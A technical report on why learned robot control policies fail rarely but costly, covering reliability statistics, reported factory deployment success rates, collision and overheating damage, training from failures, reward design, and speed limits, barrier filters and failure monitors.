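After 100 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of trials. The approximation is slightly too high for very small n, and the exact limit after ten clean trials is 26%. So the real arm that put a block in a bowl ten times out of ten with working cameras could still fail about one attempt in four.

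To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, these take 500 hours of robot time. If one of n trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7 / n, so the developer needs about 47,000 trials, or 790 hours, to support the same claim.

The calculation also requires that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's actual work. Thirty thousand trials with the same five objects under the same lamp are weak evidence of how the robot will handle a shiny object in evening light. If the developer retrains the policy halfway through, the earlier trials tested a different policy, so strictly the count has to start again. In practice, a small change probably leaves most of the old evidence relevant.

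### What reported success rates count

Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. If that figure applies to single brackets and the robot handles 100 an hour, it fails four times an hour on average. The figure does not distinguish between putting a bracket in the wrong slot and hitting the tray with the arm.

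DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be hard to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, stressed that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in one scenario and the ability to do many tasks.

AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoids, reported far fewer failures on a narrower job. During a six-day livestream in June 2026, its robots moved tablet computers between a conveyor and testing equipment in a working factory. AGIBOT (2026) gives a success rate of 99.99% over 64,828 tasks and more than 64 hours, without defining a failure. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, describes one failure. A robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked, and someone had to step in. The robot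 reported the fault, switched to another station and resumed work about two minutes later.

It is unclear what the 99.99% is a percentage of. If it refers to the 64,828 tasks, about six of them failed. But it could also refer to the line's output of 17,625 tablets, with only the two stacked tablets counted as failures. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) gives a rate of 100% for the same run, but that rate is for telling good tablets from faulty ones.

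At high volume, a small difference in success rate means many more failures. For a deployment in April 2026, AGIBOT reported a success rate of over 99% at up to 310 units an hour, with more than 140 hours of cumulative operation. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* gives 99.9% for what appears to be the same deployment. At full speed, a 99% success rate means about three failures an hour, while 99.9% means about one every three hours. The company also reported downtime losses below 4%, which could still mean more than five hours of lost production in 140.

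A claim of "no failures" can also refer to hardware alone. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* describes three humanoids from the American company Figure AI that took turns sorting packages for 200 hours in May 2026. They handled 249,560 packages without a hardware problem, but they sometimes dropped a package or put one down badly. By the 3/n rule, 200 hours without a hardware failure are still compatible with a rate of one every 67 hours. The company had planned an eight-hour shift and extended it because the robots were doing well. The run took place at the company's own headquarters, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, so it is weaker evidence of how the robots would perform in a customer's warehouse.

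*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the reliability of an earlier one-hour demonstration of package handling by Figure at about 95%. Based on interviews with roboticists, it estimates over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, for robots already working in warehouses, such as Amazon's Vulcan arm. Vulcan calls a person when it can't handle an item, and it is unclear whether the estimates count these calls as failures.

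Figure's longest published deployment was at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding, three per cycle. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts loaded. The targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and to need no human pause or reset. Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not publish how well the robots met these targets. Ninety thousand parts make 30,000 cycles, so a robot that only just met the accuracy target would have loaded parts incorrectly in about 300 cycles.

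Other companies measure how much help the robot needs. Physical Intelligence (2026), the developer of π0.5, published an account from Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. One robot ran the newer model π0.6 for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The percentage doesn't show how often they intervened, which could be 35 times for half a minute each or three or four times for five minutes each. Weave, which folds laundry with the same model, counts interventions per load. It also counts missed grasps, but only when the robot misses at least twice in a row.

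The real-robot trials of *Habilis-β* show how often a robot can need intervention when it works without a break. For an hour, each policy had to pick items from two bins and drop them into a box on a moving conveyor.

| Policy and training data | Success rate | Tasks completed per hour | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, separate demonstrations | 19.6% | 19 | 46 s |
| GR00T N1.5, separate demonstrations | 33.0% | 33 | 54 s |
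| GR00T N1.5, continuous recordings | 57.7% | 63 | 78 s |
| π0.5, continuous recordings | 67.5% | 79 | 95 s |
| Habilis-β, continuous recordings | 82.7% | 124 | 137 s |

In the continuous recordings, each repetition began where the last one had ended, so the policies learned from the small changes that build up between repetitions. The recordings also included free play without a set task. Even the best policy needed help 26 times an hour. Both missed deadlines and emergency stops by the operator counted as interventions, so the average time between interventions does not measure danger.

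None of these companies gives an average time between hardware failures. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW but gives no number. IIoT World reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has spent more than 65,000 hours in customers' facilities. That would be enough to estimate even a low failure rate if Agility published its failure count.

### How a wrong command breaks something

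In a collision, the damage depends largely on the energy the arm carries:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

An arm with a moving mass of 4 kg has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s and 8 joules at 2 m/s, so a jump in the command that quadruples its speed multiplies its energy by sixteen. A fall releases far more energy. If a Figure 03 robot, which weighs about 60 kg, falls and its center of mass drops by 0.8 m, the robot and the floor have to absorb about 470 joules.

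The gearbox can suffer even when the outside of the arm survives. Most robot motors spin much faster than the joint they drive. With a gear ratio of 100, the rotor's inertia acts on the joint as if it were 100², or 10,000, times as large. When the arm stops dead against a table, the rotor keeps turning until the gears stop it. If the gearbox and arm flex like a spring, the peak torque is

peak torque = joint speed × √(reflected inertia × stiffness)

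where the reflected inertia is the rotor's inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. With illustrative values of 2 rad/s, 0.5 kg·m² and 10,000 Nm per radian, the gears take about 140 Nm. Limiting the motor current can't prevent this peak, because the torque comes from the rotor's momentum. Limiting the speed can, since half the speed means half the peak torque.

Pushing against something solid damages motors more slowly. A motor that pushes without turning converts all its electrical power into heat, and the heat grows with the square of the torque. Suppose a motor running at its rated torque settles at 80 °C above room temperature, with a thermal time constant of one minute. At twice the torque, it would heat up toward 320 °C above room temperature and pass 80 °C above after about 17 seconds. An arm that pushes on a cupboard for half a minute could therefore overheat a motor without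 moving abruptly, unless its controller limits the heating.

Jitter wears parts out. If a joint's target reverses at every 20 ms step, the gears go through 90,000 load cycles an hour. A ball bearing's life is usually estimated as inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so a tremor that raises the effective load by 25% cuts the bearing's life roughly in half. Cables that bend with the joint can also fatigue.

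The forearm was the part of Figure AI's robots that failed most often at BMW. The company says this is because the forearm has to fit three directions of movement into a tight space and get rid of the heat. For the next model, it removed the cables that moved with the wrist and a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist's motors. These changes show which parts were vulnerable, but the company does not link the failures to wrong commands, and ordinary use could have caused all of them.

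A robot's error can cost more in ruined products or lost production than in damage to the robot. A dropped tablet may have to be scrapped. Li Long, who runs the robotics business at the factory in AgiBot's livestream, told Zhang that a single malfunction can disrupt a production line with dozens of workers.

### An estimate of the cost per task

The expected cost of breakage is

cost per task = chance of a harmful command × chance that it breaks something × cost of the breakage

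The policy in the middle row of the first table issues a harmful command in 0.3% of one-minute tasks. If one in a hundred of those commands breaks the robot, it will break about once every 33,000 tasks, or 556 hours of operation.

Suppose the robot is a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that went on sale at 99,000 yuan, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robot rental service booms in China*. Assume that a repair costs a fifth of that price, or 19,800 yuan, and takes a week. China Daily gives a typical rent of 2,500 to 3,500 yuan a day for the G1, so a week of lost rent comes to about 21,000 yuan. Each breakage therefore costs about 40,800 yuan, or $6,000.

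The expected cost is then about 1.2 yuan per task, or nearly 590 yuan over an eight-hour day, which is about a fifth of the daily rent. If a robot instead drops a package in one task out of a hundred, at a cost of 20 yuan each time, the expected cost is only 0.2 yuan per task. That is a sixth as much, even though the drops are over 300 times as frequent as the breakages.

A fleet of a hundred of these robots, each working eight hours a day, seven days a week, would have about ten breakages a week. A developer with one robot in a laboratory might not see a breakage for months.

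The most uncertain assumption is that one harmful command in a hundred breaks something. If the true share is one in a thousand, the cost falls to 0.12 yuan per task. If it is one in ten, the cost rises to 12 yuan, more than the rent. Camera-fault experiments and simulated force limits roughly indicate how often errors lead to hard contact, but not how often hard contact breaks a part. The estimate also omits injuries and the wages of people who watch the robots. China Daily reports that many rental companies still send a technician with every robot.

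### Public incidents and their causes

It is rarely possible to tell from a video why a robot is thrashing. To trace the motion to a learned policy, an investigator needs a log of the observations, commands and measured joint positions, and must know which controller was active. If the commands were sensible but the joints did not follow them, the hardware is the likely cause. If the commands jumped while the observations were accurate, the cause is more likely the policy or the software that joins its action chunks.

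AgiBot's engineers had this kind of access. Between December 2025 and the livestream in June, they and the factory's staff found and fixed about 60 problems. Zhang reports that these included sensor misreadings that made robots collide and mismatched communication protocols that caused commands to be lost. A learned policy may well have generated the robots' motions from the misreadings, but the published account does not include how those motions were computed.

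According to NDTV, a humanoid robot at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing in August fell onto its back after its remote-control connection reportedly failed, then flung its arms and legs about while engineers tried to hold it down. Adnkronos also reports that the remote control had stopped working. Neither outlet names the robot's maker or the type of controller.

A lost connection would explain why the operators could not stop the robot, but not why its limbs kept moving. The motion might have come from a learned balance controller that had never been trained for that position, a fixed routine that kept running, or a hardware fault. Whatever the cause, the robot seems to have lacked a safe automatic response to losing the connection to its remote.

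The same month, a sprinting robot ran past the finish line at full speed during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games. It hit a padded wall, staggered backward and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. Several videos appear to show the same crash, but the magazine *Futurism* could not confirm the footage (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*). The crash illustrates how much energy a fall releases, but it does not show whether the robot's controller failed to brake, an operator sent the stop command too late, or the track was too short.

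According to Futurism, a whistleblower at Figure warned that the company's robots were strong enough to crush a human skull. The whistleblower also described a robot that suddenly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and allegedly leaving a deep gash in the steel door. If the account is accurate, it shows how much force the robot could deliver, but the malfunction could have come from a learned policy, a motor controller or a sensor.

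The case most specifically linked to training involves a Unitree G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd in China. It thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and struck a man who had tried to catch it, bloodying his nose. Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival company Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning. According to Futurism, he wrote that the robot learned to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

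Chen's explanation is plausible, because a reward that depends only on getting up does not discourage a wild kick. Futurism adds that G1 robots in other videos often thrash after falling, though not always, which fits a learned behavior better than a one-off hardware fault. But Chen says he works for a competitor, and his post includes neither the reward function nor a log of the fall. If he is right, the policy was doing what its training had rewarded rather than making a rare prediction error, and it would probably kick again after a similar fall.

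## Why these failures are expensive to learn from

To train an error out of a policy, developers need a training signal, meaning data that distinguishes the error from the right action. The signal can be a demonstration, which records what a person did in each situation, or a correction, which does the same in a situation the policy itself brought about. It can also be a success label, which is a single yes or no for a whole attempt, or a reinforcement learning reward, which is a number given at every step or only at the end.

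A policy that sends 50 commands a second sends 3,000 in a one-minute attempt. If a cup slips and the attempt is only labeled "failed", the label doesn't show which command was wrong. A correction would also show what the arm should have done when the cup slipped.

### The price of a hundred examples

If a robot fails once in 1,000 tasks, it has to perform about 100,000 tasks to produce 100 examples of failure. At a minute per task, that takes one robot ten weeks of nonstop work. Someone also has to judge every outcome, which adds 139 hours of work at five seconds each, nearly all of it spent on successes. If one failure in a hundred breaks the arm, collecting 100 examples will also require about one repair.

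As a policy improves, it takes more tasks to collect the same number of failures. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 tasks, and 100 examples of failure are always enough to halve the failure rate. The first halving takes 100,000 tasks and the second takes 200,000. Reaching about one failure in a million takes ten halvings, or 102 million tasks in total.

QT-Opt, an early system, learned to grasp from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). But missed grasps are common and usually harmless, so they are much easier to collect than rare, violent errors.

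### Corrections and practice on a real robot

A person who takes over can show a robot how to recover before it fails. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined such takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, they typically recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a small network to recognize success in camera images. The robot then practiced while an operator stood ready to take over with a 3D mouse. The robot received a reward only for completing the task, and a small penalty for gripper actions in tasks that involved grasping.

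With HIL-SERL, most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while fitting a timing belt onto pulleys took six. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%, in most cases with a similar number of episodes and corrections. When HIL-SERL was given 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of memory-card trials and never assembled a car dashboard.

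Practice also taught some of the policies to recover from a lost grip. When the researchers forced a gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the part again and continued. They present these recoveries as examples and give no success rate.

Such short training is unlikely to remove rare failures. A robot can make at most 720 ten-second attempts in two hours, so it has only about a 50% chance of encountering a one-in-1,000 failure at all. The 100 test trials without a failure can't rule out such a rare one either.

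A newer method, *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses each intervention more fully. When the operator takes over, training lowers the estimated value of up to ten actions the robot chose just before. The operator can also mark a state as unrecoverable, and training then gives that state the same value as never finishing the task. On five real tasks, the policies reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice and ended at between 91.7% and 100%, over 60 trials per task.

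With the same 20 demonstrations per task, HIL-SERL ended with success rates between 0% and 16.7%. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, but it suggests that HIL-SERL's perfect scores do not always carry over to other robots and tasks.

Both systems train a separate policy for each task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, developed a method called RECAP to improve a large VLA through practice:

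1. The robot attempts the task, with an operator sometimes taking over, and people label each attempt as a success or failure.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Training marks an action as good if the task then goes sufficiently well compared with that prediction. It always marks human corrections as good.
4. The policy trains on good and bad actions together, with the mark as an extra input. On the robot, this input is set to "good".

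RECAP roughly halved the failure rate at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour. But each round of practice at assembling boxes took 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. If every attempt ran to its ten-minute limit, one round would take 160 hours of robot time.

RECAP can also remove a specific mistake. In one test, the starting policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. But the researchers had laid the shirt in a position that often led to the mistake, so they had many examples of it. Developers rarely know how to trigger a twitch that occurs once in 1,000 tasks.

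Amin and colleagues doubt that human corrections alone can fix everything, because an operator taking over disrupts the task and even experts intervene inconsistently. Corrections work especially poorly for twitches, which can be over before an operator reacts.

### Learning across a fleet

A fleet collects rare failures sooner. With 96 robots, the 100,000 one-minute tasks in the earlier example take about 17 hours instead of ten weeks.

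*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system of this size. People first train a policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only label outcomes and reset the scene, while the policy learns from the fleet's own successful actions. To use a failed attempt, the software takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before its end, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and trains the policy more often on the closest matches, typically ten.

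On a phone-packaging task, this raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials each, on robots that were not used to collect training data. During the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per 35 robot-hours. Because the other robots kept working, faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

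The method needs a success that resembles the failure. If no robot has recovered from a certain kind of slip, there is no recovery to imitate. The search may also miss a mistake made long before the attempt ended.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, used reinforcement learning on 16 two-armed robots instead. A single policy averaged 95% success on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. The method estimates a range of outcomes for each situation, partly so that averaging does not hide rare successes. It also favors the better outcomes, which could make an action that usually works but occasionally fails badly look safer than it is.

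### Failed attempts that count as successes

These methods all depend on correct labels. A false success is a failed attempt that the robot's own check recorded as a success. This can happen when the gripper opens at roughly the right place but the cube lands 2 cm off target. A policy trained on that label learns to imitate the failed attempt.

When failures are rare, wrong labels also make them hard to find. Suppose an automatic check misses a third of all failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes. In 100,000 tasks with 100 failures, it labels about 33 failures as successes. It flags the other 67, but also 999 successes. Someone then has to review more than a thousand recordings, 94% of which show nothing wrong.

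Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested which sensors reveal false successes. In simulation, a scripted controller moved the ALOHA robot through a cube-transfer task and a peg-insertion task while the position and friction of the objects varied. Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check of the joint readings had accepted. According to the simulator, 47.6% of the accepted cube transfers and 31.8% of the accepted insertions had failed. The varied conditions and the crude check made false successes common, so these rates don't show how often they occur elsewhere.

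Bedi then trained two kinds of detector to find the false successes. One used joint velocities from the whole attempt, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image. The table shows results on 150 test attempts per task.

| Task | Detector input | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint velocities | 97.2% | 97.5% |
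| Cube transfer | Final image | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | Joint velocities | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 93.8% | 99.0% |

The results for joint velocities are probably better than they would be on a real robot. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the detector relied on tiny differences that real sensor noise would hide. The controller also steered toward the peg's true position, which a camera-based policy has to estimate. Adding force readings made no measurable difference.

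A camera check therefore seems safer for judging the outcome, but an image of a correctly seated peg doesn't show whether the arm hit the socket hard on the way.

### Finding and staging failures in simulation

Failures in simulation don't damage hardware, so developers can cause them on purpose, but they still have to know which conditions to test. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) automated the search for conditions that make a policy fail in *RoboMD*. They recorded successes and failures under different conditions, such as changes in lighting or object color, and trained a network to place attempts with the same outcome close together on a kind of map. A second policy learned to move across this map toward failures. At each step, the expected outcome came from the nearest recorded attempt, so this training didn't require running a robot.

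The search found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods based on vision-language models. Retraining on those weaknesses improved the robot's policy with much less data. However, the method needs some recorded failures to start from, and it is better suited to finding a problem with dim light than to finding a twitch caused by the policy's own random numbers.

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, staged failures directly. Their software plans a pick-and-place movement in simulation and then spoils it in one of several ways:

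- **Collision:** the planner ignores obstacles, so the arm hits the object or the table.
- **Miss:** the software shifts the grasp target, so the gripper closes on air.
- **Fall:** random rotations shake the object loose while the arm carries it.
- **Jitter:** the software adds a small random error to the joints at every step.
- **Recovery:** the arm collides, and the planner then finds a clear path and finishes the task.

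Automatic checks discard attempts that did not go wrong as intended. The simulator produced about 12,500 attempts, including normal ones, and the researchers added about 14,000 from other data sets. Every frame has a progress score between 0 and 1. In a failed grasp, for example, the score rises until the gripper misses, then drops. A vision-language model learns to predict this score from images and the instruction, so it can supply a reward throughout an attempt.

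The model's predictions were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model. Without failures in the training data, the error was 0.131. It rose to 0.259 on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots.

On a real robot arm, adding the predicted scores to reinforcement learning raised the number of successes in ten trials from six to eight for stacking cups and from four to seven for putting a ball in a basket. With so few trials, both gains could be due to chance.

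The staged failures only partly resemble the ones in this report. Jitter here means a small error at every step, while a twitch is one large jump. The scores come from rules that the researchers wrote, so a low error shows that the model reproduces those rules, but not that the scores reflect damage. The model also sees only images, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a hard push if nothing moves. Only 255 of the simulated attempts belong to the recovery group, in which the robot collides but still succeeds, and a plain success label would miss those collisions.

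### World models that predict too much success

A learned world model replaces the physics simulator with a network that predicts future camera images from the current image and the planned actions. A policy could practice in it without risk to a robot, but the practice is useful only if the model predicts failure when the actions are bad. Most recorded robot data shows successes, so a model may learn to predict success whatever the robot does.

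Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of such models in *MiraBench*. They altered successful movements in six ways: too little grip force, early release, a slip during carrying, oscillating contact, a tilted wrist, and overshooting on the approach. Some models received the altered motor commands, and others received a description in words. A vision-language model then judged whether each predicted video showed a failure. The benchmark's automatic judgments matched those of human experts more than 85% of the time.

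The 12 models preserved the failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases, and only three did so in more than half. Further training on successful recordings raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate on normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but cut the share of failures it preserved from 48.7% to 23.1%. Using a larger model did not help, since the larger DreamDojo preserved only 12.8% even before this training.

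Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because each model was probably tested on about 39 cases (almost all the scores are multiples of 1/39). The top score, from the video model Wan 2.1, may also be misleading. Yang and colleagues warn that the model's poor video quality makes it less able to show a recognizable success.

The benchmark does not show how accurately world models predict contact. The researchers inferred from basic physics that each altered movement should fail, so the scores do not compare predictions with contact measured on a robot. The predicted videos also contain no forces. Still, the results show a risk in training policies inside a world model. If the model shows a loosely held bottle arriving safely, the policy will be rewarded for a grip that would drop the bottle.

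### Rewards and violent successes

Even perfect labels do not discourage a robot from succeeding violently. RECAP's reward is

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt,
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant,
- −1 at every other step.

Suppose a careful movement takes 500 steps, while a rougher one that bangs into a shelf takes 400. If both succeed, the rough movement scores about 100 points more. If it also causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts and C is 10,000, the average loss is only 10 points. Training therefore favors the rough movement.

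HIL-SERL's reward has a similar effect because it discounts later rewards, which makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. People can label some rough successes as failures. In RECAP's espresso task, for instance, spilling coffee or dropping the portafilter counted as a failure. A hard knock that leaves no visible trace is more difficult to label.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty:

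reward = 1 for success − λ × number of hard contacts

The weight λ is difficult to choose. Suppose an inexperienced policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and averages 0.5 hard contacts per attempt. With λ = 1, attempting the task scores −0.4 on average and holding still scores 0, so the policy may learn to barely move. With λ = 0.1, attempting the task scores +0.05.

Later, the same policy might succeed in 95% of attempts and make one hard contact per hundred. Trying would then score 0.94 even with λ = 1, so a large contact penalty is less likely to stop a policy that can already do the task. Developers can train by imitation first and add the contact penalty afterward, or raise λ gradually. Penalizing every step also discourages standing still, but it brings back the incentive to rush.

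Even with a penalty for hard contact, a robot has trouble learning to avoid it when it is rare. If it occurs once in 1,000 attempts, most rounds of practice contain too few examples to show which actions cause it. Applying the penalty also requires a way to measure contact.

### More experience or explicit limits

Researchers disagree about whether more data and experience will eventually remove rare failures. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed data sets can't fully capture these failures, whereas a fleet keeps encountering new objects, rare situations and recoveries, and every robot benefits when the shared policy improves. A larger fleet also encounters rare events more often. The 102 million tasks in the earlier estimate would take 96 robots two years, but 10,000 robots only a week.

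An explicit limit, by contrast, covers only the hazards that someone thought of, and it can prevent useful actions. In a mild example from ReF-HIL, a learned boundary keeps the policy close to actions people have taken. The boundary raised success by 18.3 percentage points on a cable-routing task, but removing it on a gear-assembly task raised success from 95% to 100%.

Agia argues that scale will not be enough, because a robot in an open environment will eventually meet a situation that it handles badly, however large its training set. Agia points to self-driving cars, where reliability in rare situations came from many mechanisms around the learned model as well as from more data. For robots, Agia proposes monitors, better planning, and tools that trace failures to particular demonstrations.

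Another reason to use hard limits on speed or force is that they work from the first hour, without any examples of damage. They also stay in place when the policy is retrained, whereas retraining can bring back an error that an earlier version had stopped making.

The number of examples needed depends on how many separate causes the failures have. If all the failures in the one-in-1,000 example share a cause, such as a badly placed camera, 100 examples may be enough to fix it. If they have 1,000 equally common causes, each occurs once in a million tasks, and collecting 100 examples of each takes 100 million tasks. Agia's argument is strongest if new causes keep appearing as the surroundings change.

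It also matters whether a robot can measure the harm directly. A controller can limit joint speed without understanding the scene, but limiting speed or force won't make the robot go back for a dropped bottle.

Experiments so far show that experience can remove common failures. On the phone-packaging task, the failure rate fell from about one in five to one in sixty. But tests of 60 to 120 trials can't show what happens to failures that occur once in 1,000 tasks, and success rates don't measure whether the robots also became gentler. For preventing violent motion, the case for explicit limits is therefore stronger than the case for learning from experience, because limits don't depend on collecting examples of the harm. HIL-SERL already combines the two in tasks with contact. Its policy learns by trial and error, while a compliant controller restricts how far the policy's targets can move.

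## Whether limits and monitors catch the errors in time

Developers can protect a robot from its policy's errors by changing commands that exceed a set limit before they reach the servo, for example by capping how far a joint may move in one step. These limits work without predicting failure, but they cover only the hazards that someone has written a limit for. A runtime monitor instead predicts whether the task is failing, so that the robot can stop or call a person. It can respond to errors that nobody anticipated, but its warnings may be wrong or late.

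Some robots run without limits or monitors. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) points out that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's outputs to the motors without checking them against any bounds, and that π0 streams its actions over a network connection without validating them.

### Position and speed limits

Clipping replaces a command outside an allowed range with the nearest value inside it. If a joint may turn between −90 and 90 degrees, a command of 120 becomes 90. A velocity clamp limits the change from one step to the next:

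new command = previous position + requested change, cut to at most ± the limit

Clipping needs only the range, while the clamp also needs the previous position. Both are fast. Gupta's open-source toolkit, SafeContract, adds less than 13 microseconds per step.

A limit on how far a joint can move per step works well against brief spikes but only delays a lasting error. Suppose the limit is 0.01 radian per 20 ms step, and the policy commands a jump of 0.5 radian. If the jump lasts for one command, the joint moves 0.01 radian and comes back. If the policy keeps commanding the wrong target, the joint reaches it after a second. The limit also doesn't restrict acceleration, so the policy can still command the joint to go from rest to 0.5 rad/s within one step, which requires 25 rad/s².

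The range and speed limits can also conflict. Suppose the joint's upper limit is 90 degrees, a bump has pushed it to 95, and the policy commands 80. Clipping to the range leaves the command unchanged because 80 is allowed. With a speed limit of 2 degrees per step, the clamp then changes the command to 93, which is out of range. SafeContract therefore clips the command again, to 90, but the joint now has to move 5 degrees in one step. No command satisfies both limits from 95 degrees, so the developer has to decide which limit matters more. The conflict arises only if the joint starts out of range, because a step from one allowed position toward another stays within the range.

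Limits that are too tight interfere with good motion. Gupta found that a common speed limit would have cut a significant share of the experts' actions. SafeContract instead sets its position bounds from demonstrations. It uses split-conformal prediction, which chooses limits that should contain a given share of comparable new data. With a target of 95%, the bounds covered 97.9% of held-out data and were 25% tighter than bounds set at four standard deviations.

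The toolkit sets each joint's speed limit at the 99th percentile of the changes in the demonstrations, so an operator would exceed any one limit in about 1% of steps. On a robot with 14 joints, if the joints moved independently, at least one would exceed its limit in about 13% of steps. A violation alone therefore does not indicate danger.

### Barrier filters

A control barrier function ties the permitted motion to how close the robot is to a hazard. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the filter requires

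rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α = 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, and at up to 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. The filter leaves commands that satisfy the condition unchanged and replaces any other command with the closest one that satisfies it. A hand moving diagonally toward a wall therefore slows its approach to the wall but keeps its speed along it.

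Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, combine this idea with a pull toward the goal. They divide the tabletop into a grid and give every point a value V, which is 0 at the goal, 1 at the obstacles, and varies smoothly in between without dips where the hand could get stuck. The filter accepts a velocity u only if

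∇V · u ≤ −k × V

where ∇V is the gradient, which points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and k is a positive constant. The hand must therefore keep moving toward lower values. If the policy's velocity violates the condition, the nearest safe one is

u − ((∇V · u + kV) / |∇V|²) × ∇V

For example, suppose V is 0.5 and rises by 2 per meter toward an obstacle, and k is 0.2 per second. If the policy commands 30 cm/s toward the obstacle and 20 cm/s sideways, the filter changes the motion toward the obstacle to 5 cm/s away from it and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

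The guarantee holds only if the obstacle map and the robot's measured position are accurate. If an obstacle is 3 cm closer than the map indicates, the rule with α = 2 lets the hand hit it at up to 6 cm/s. If the obstacle is missing from the map, the filter doesn't slow the hand as it approaches. If the map comes from a camera whose image has frozen, the filter steers around the obstacles' old positions even after they have moved.

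Fawn and Scheutz leave out cases in which the robot is already touching an obstacle, and they warn that recalculating V may take too long when conditions change quickly. They demonstrated the method on a simulated arm whose hand moved in a plane, and did not measure how often it prevented collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They tested a whole-arm filter that prevented most of π0.5's collisions in simulation, though the robot still collided in about one run in eleven.

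### Motion statistics that predict failure

A developer might count how often a policy exceeds its limits and use the count as a warning that the task is failing. Gupta tested this idea on three kinds of policy. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, which picks its motions from a learned set of discrete tokens, pushed a T-shaped block onto a target in a simulated task called PushT. ACT, which outputs chunks of continuous actions, transferred a cube between the arms of a simulated ALOHA robot. Gupta ran 450 episodes without enforcing the limits (200 for each PushT policy and 50 for ACT) and another 450 with the limits enforced.

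The two PushT policies, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, succeeded about equally often, but VQ-BeT moved less smoothly. Its mean jerk was 21.6, compared with 8.0 for Diffusion Policy, and it exceeded the speed limit 1,847 times, compared with 772. Gupta attributes this to jumps between tokens. Diffusion Policy stalled for 117 steps in total, and VQ-BeT for only one.

The table shows how well each statistic separated failed from successful episodes, measured by AUROC. It covers 100 episodes for each PushT policy and 50 for ACT.

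| Statistic | VQ-BeT (PushT) | Diffusion Policy (PushT) | ACT (ALOHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of successive movements | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Direction reversals were the only statistic that predicted failure well for all three policies, probably because a policy that keeps reversing makes little progress. Speed violations were nearly useless for two of them. Diffusion Policy succeeded slightly more often in episodes with more violations, and Gupta attributes this to the larger movements in successful runs.

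These scores measure the prediction of task failure, not of damage. A speed limit can prevent a violent jump even if violations don't help predict whether the block will reach its target. The result is therefore a reason not to use violation counts as an alarm, but not a reason to remove the limits.

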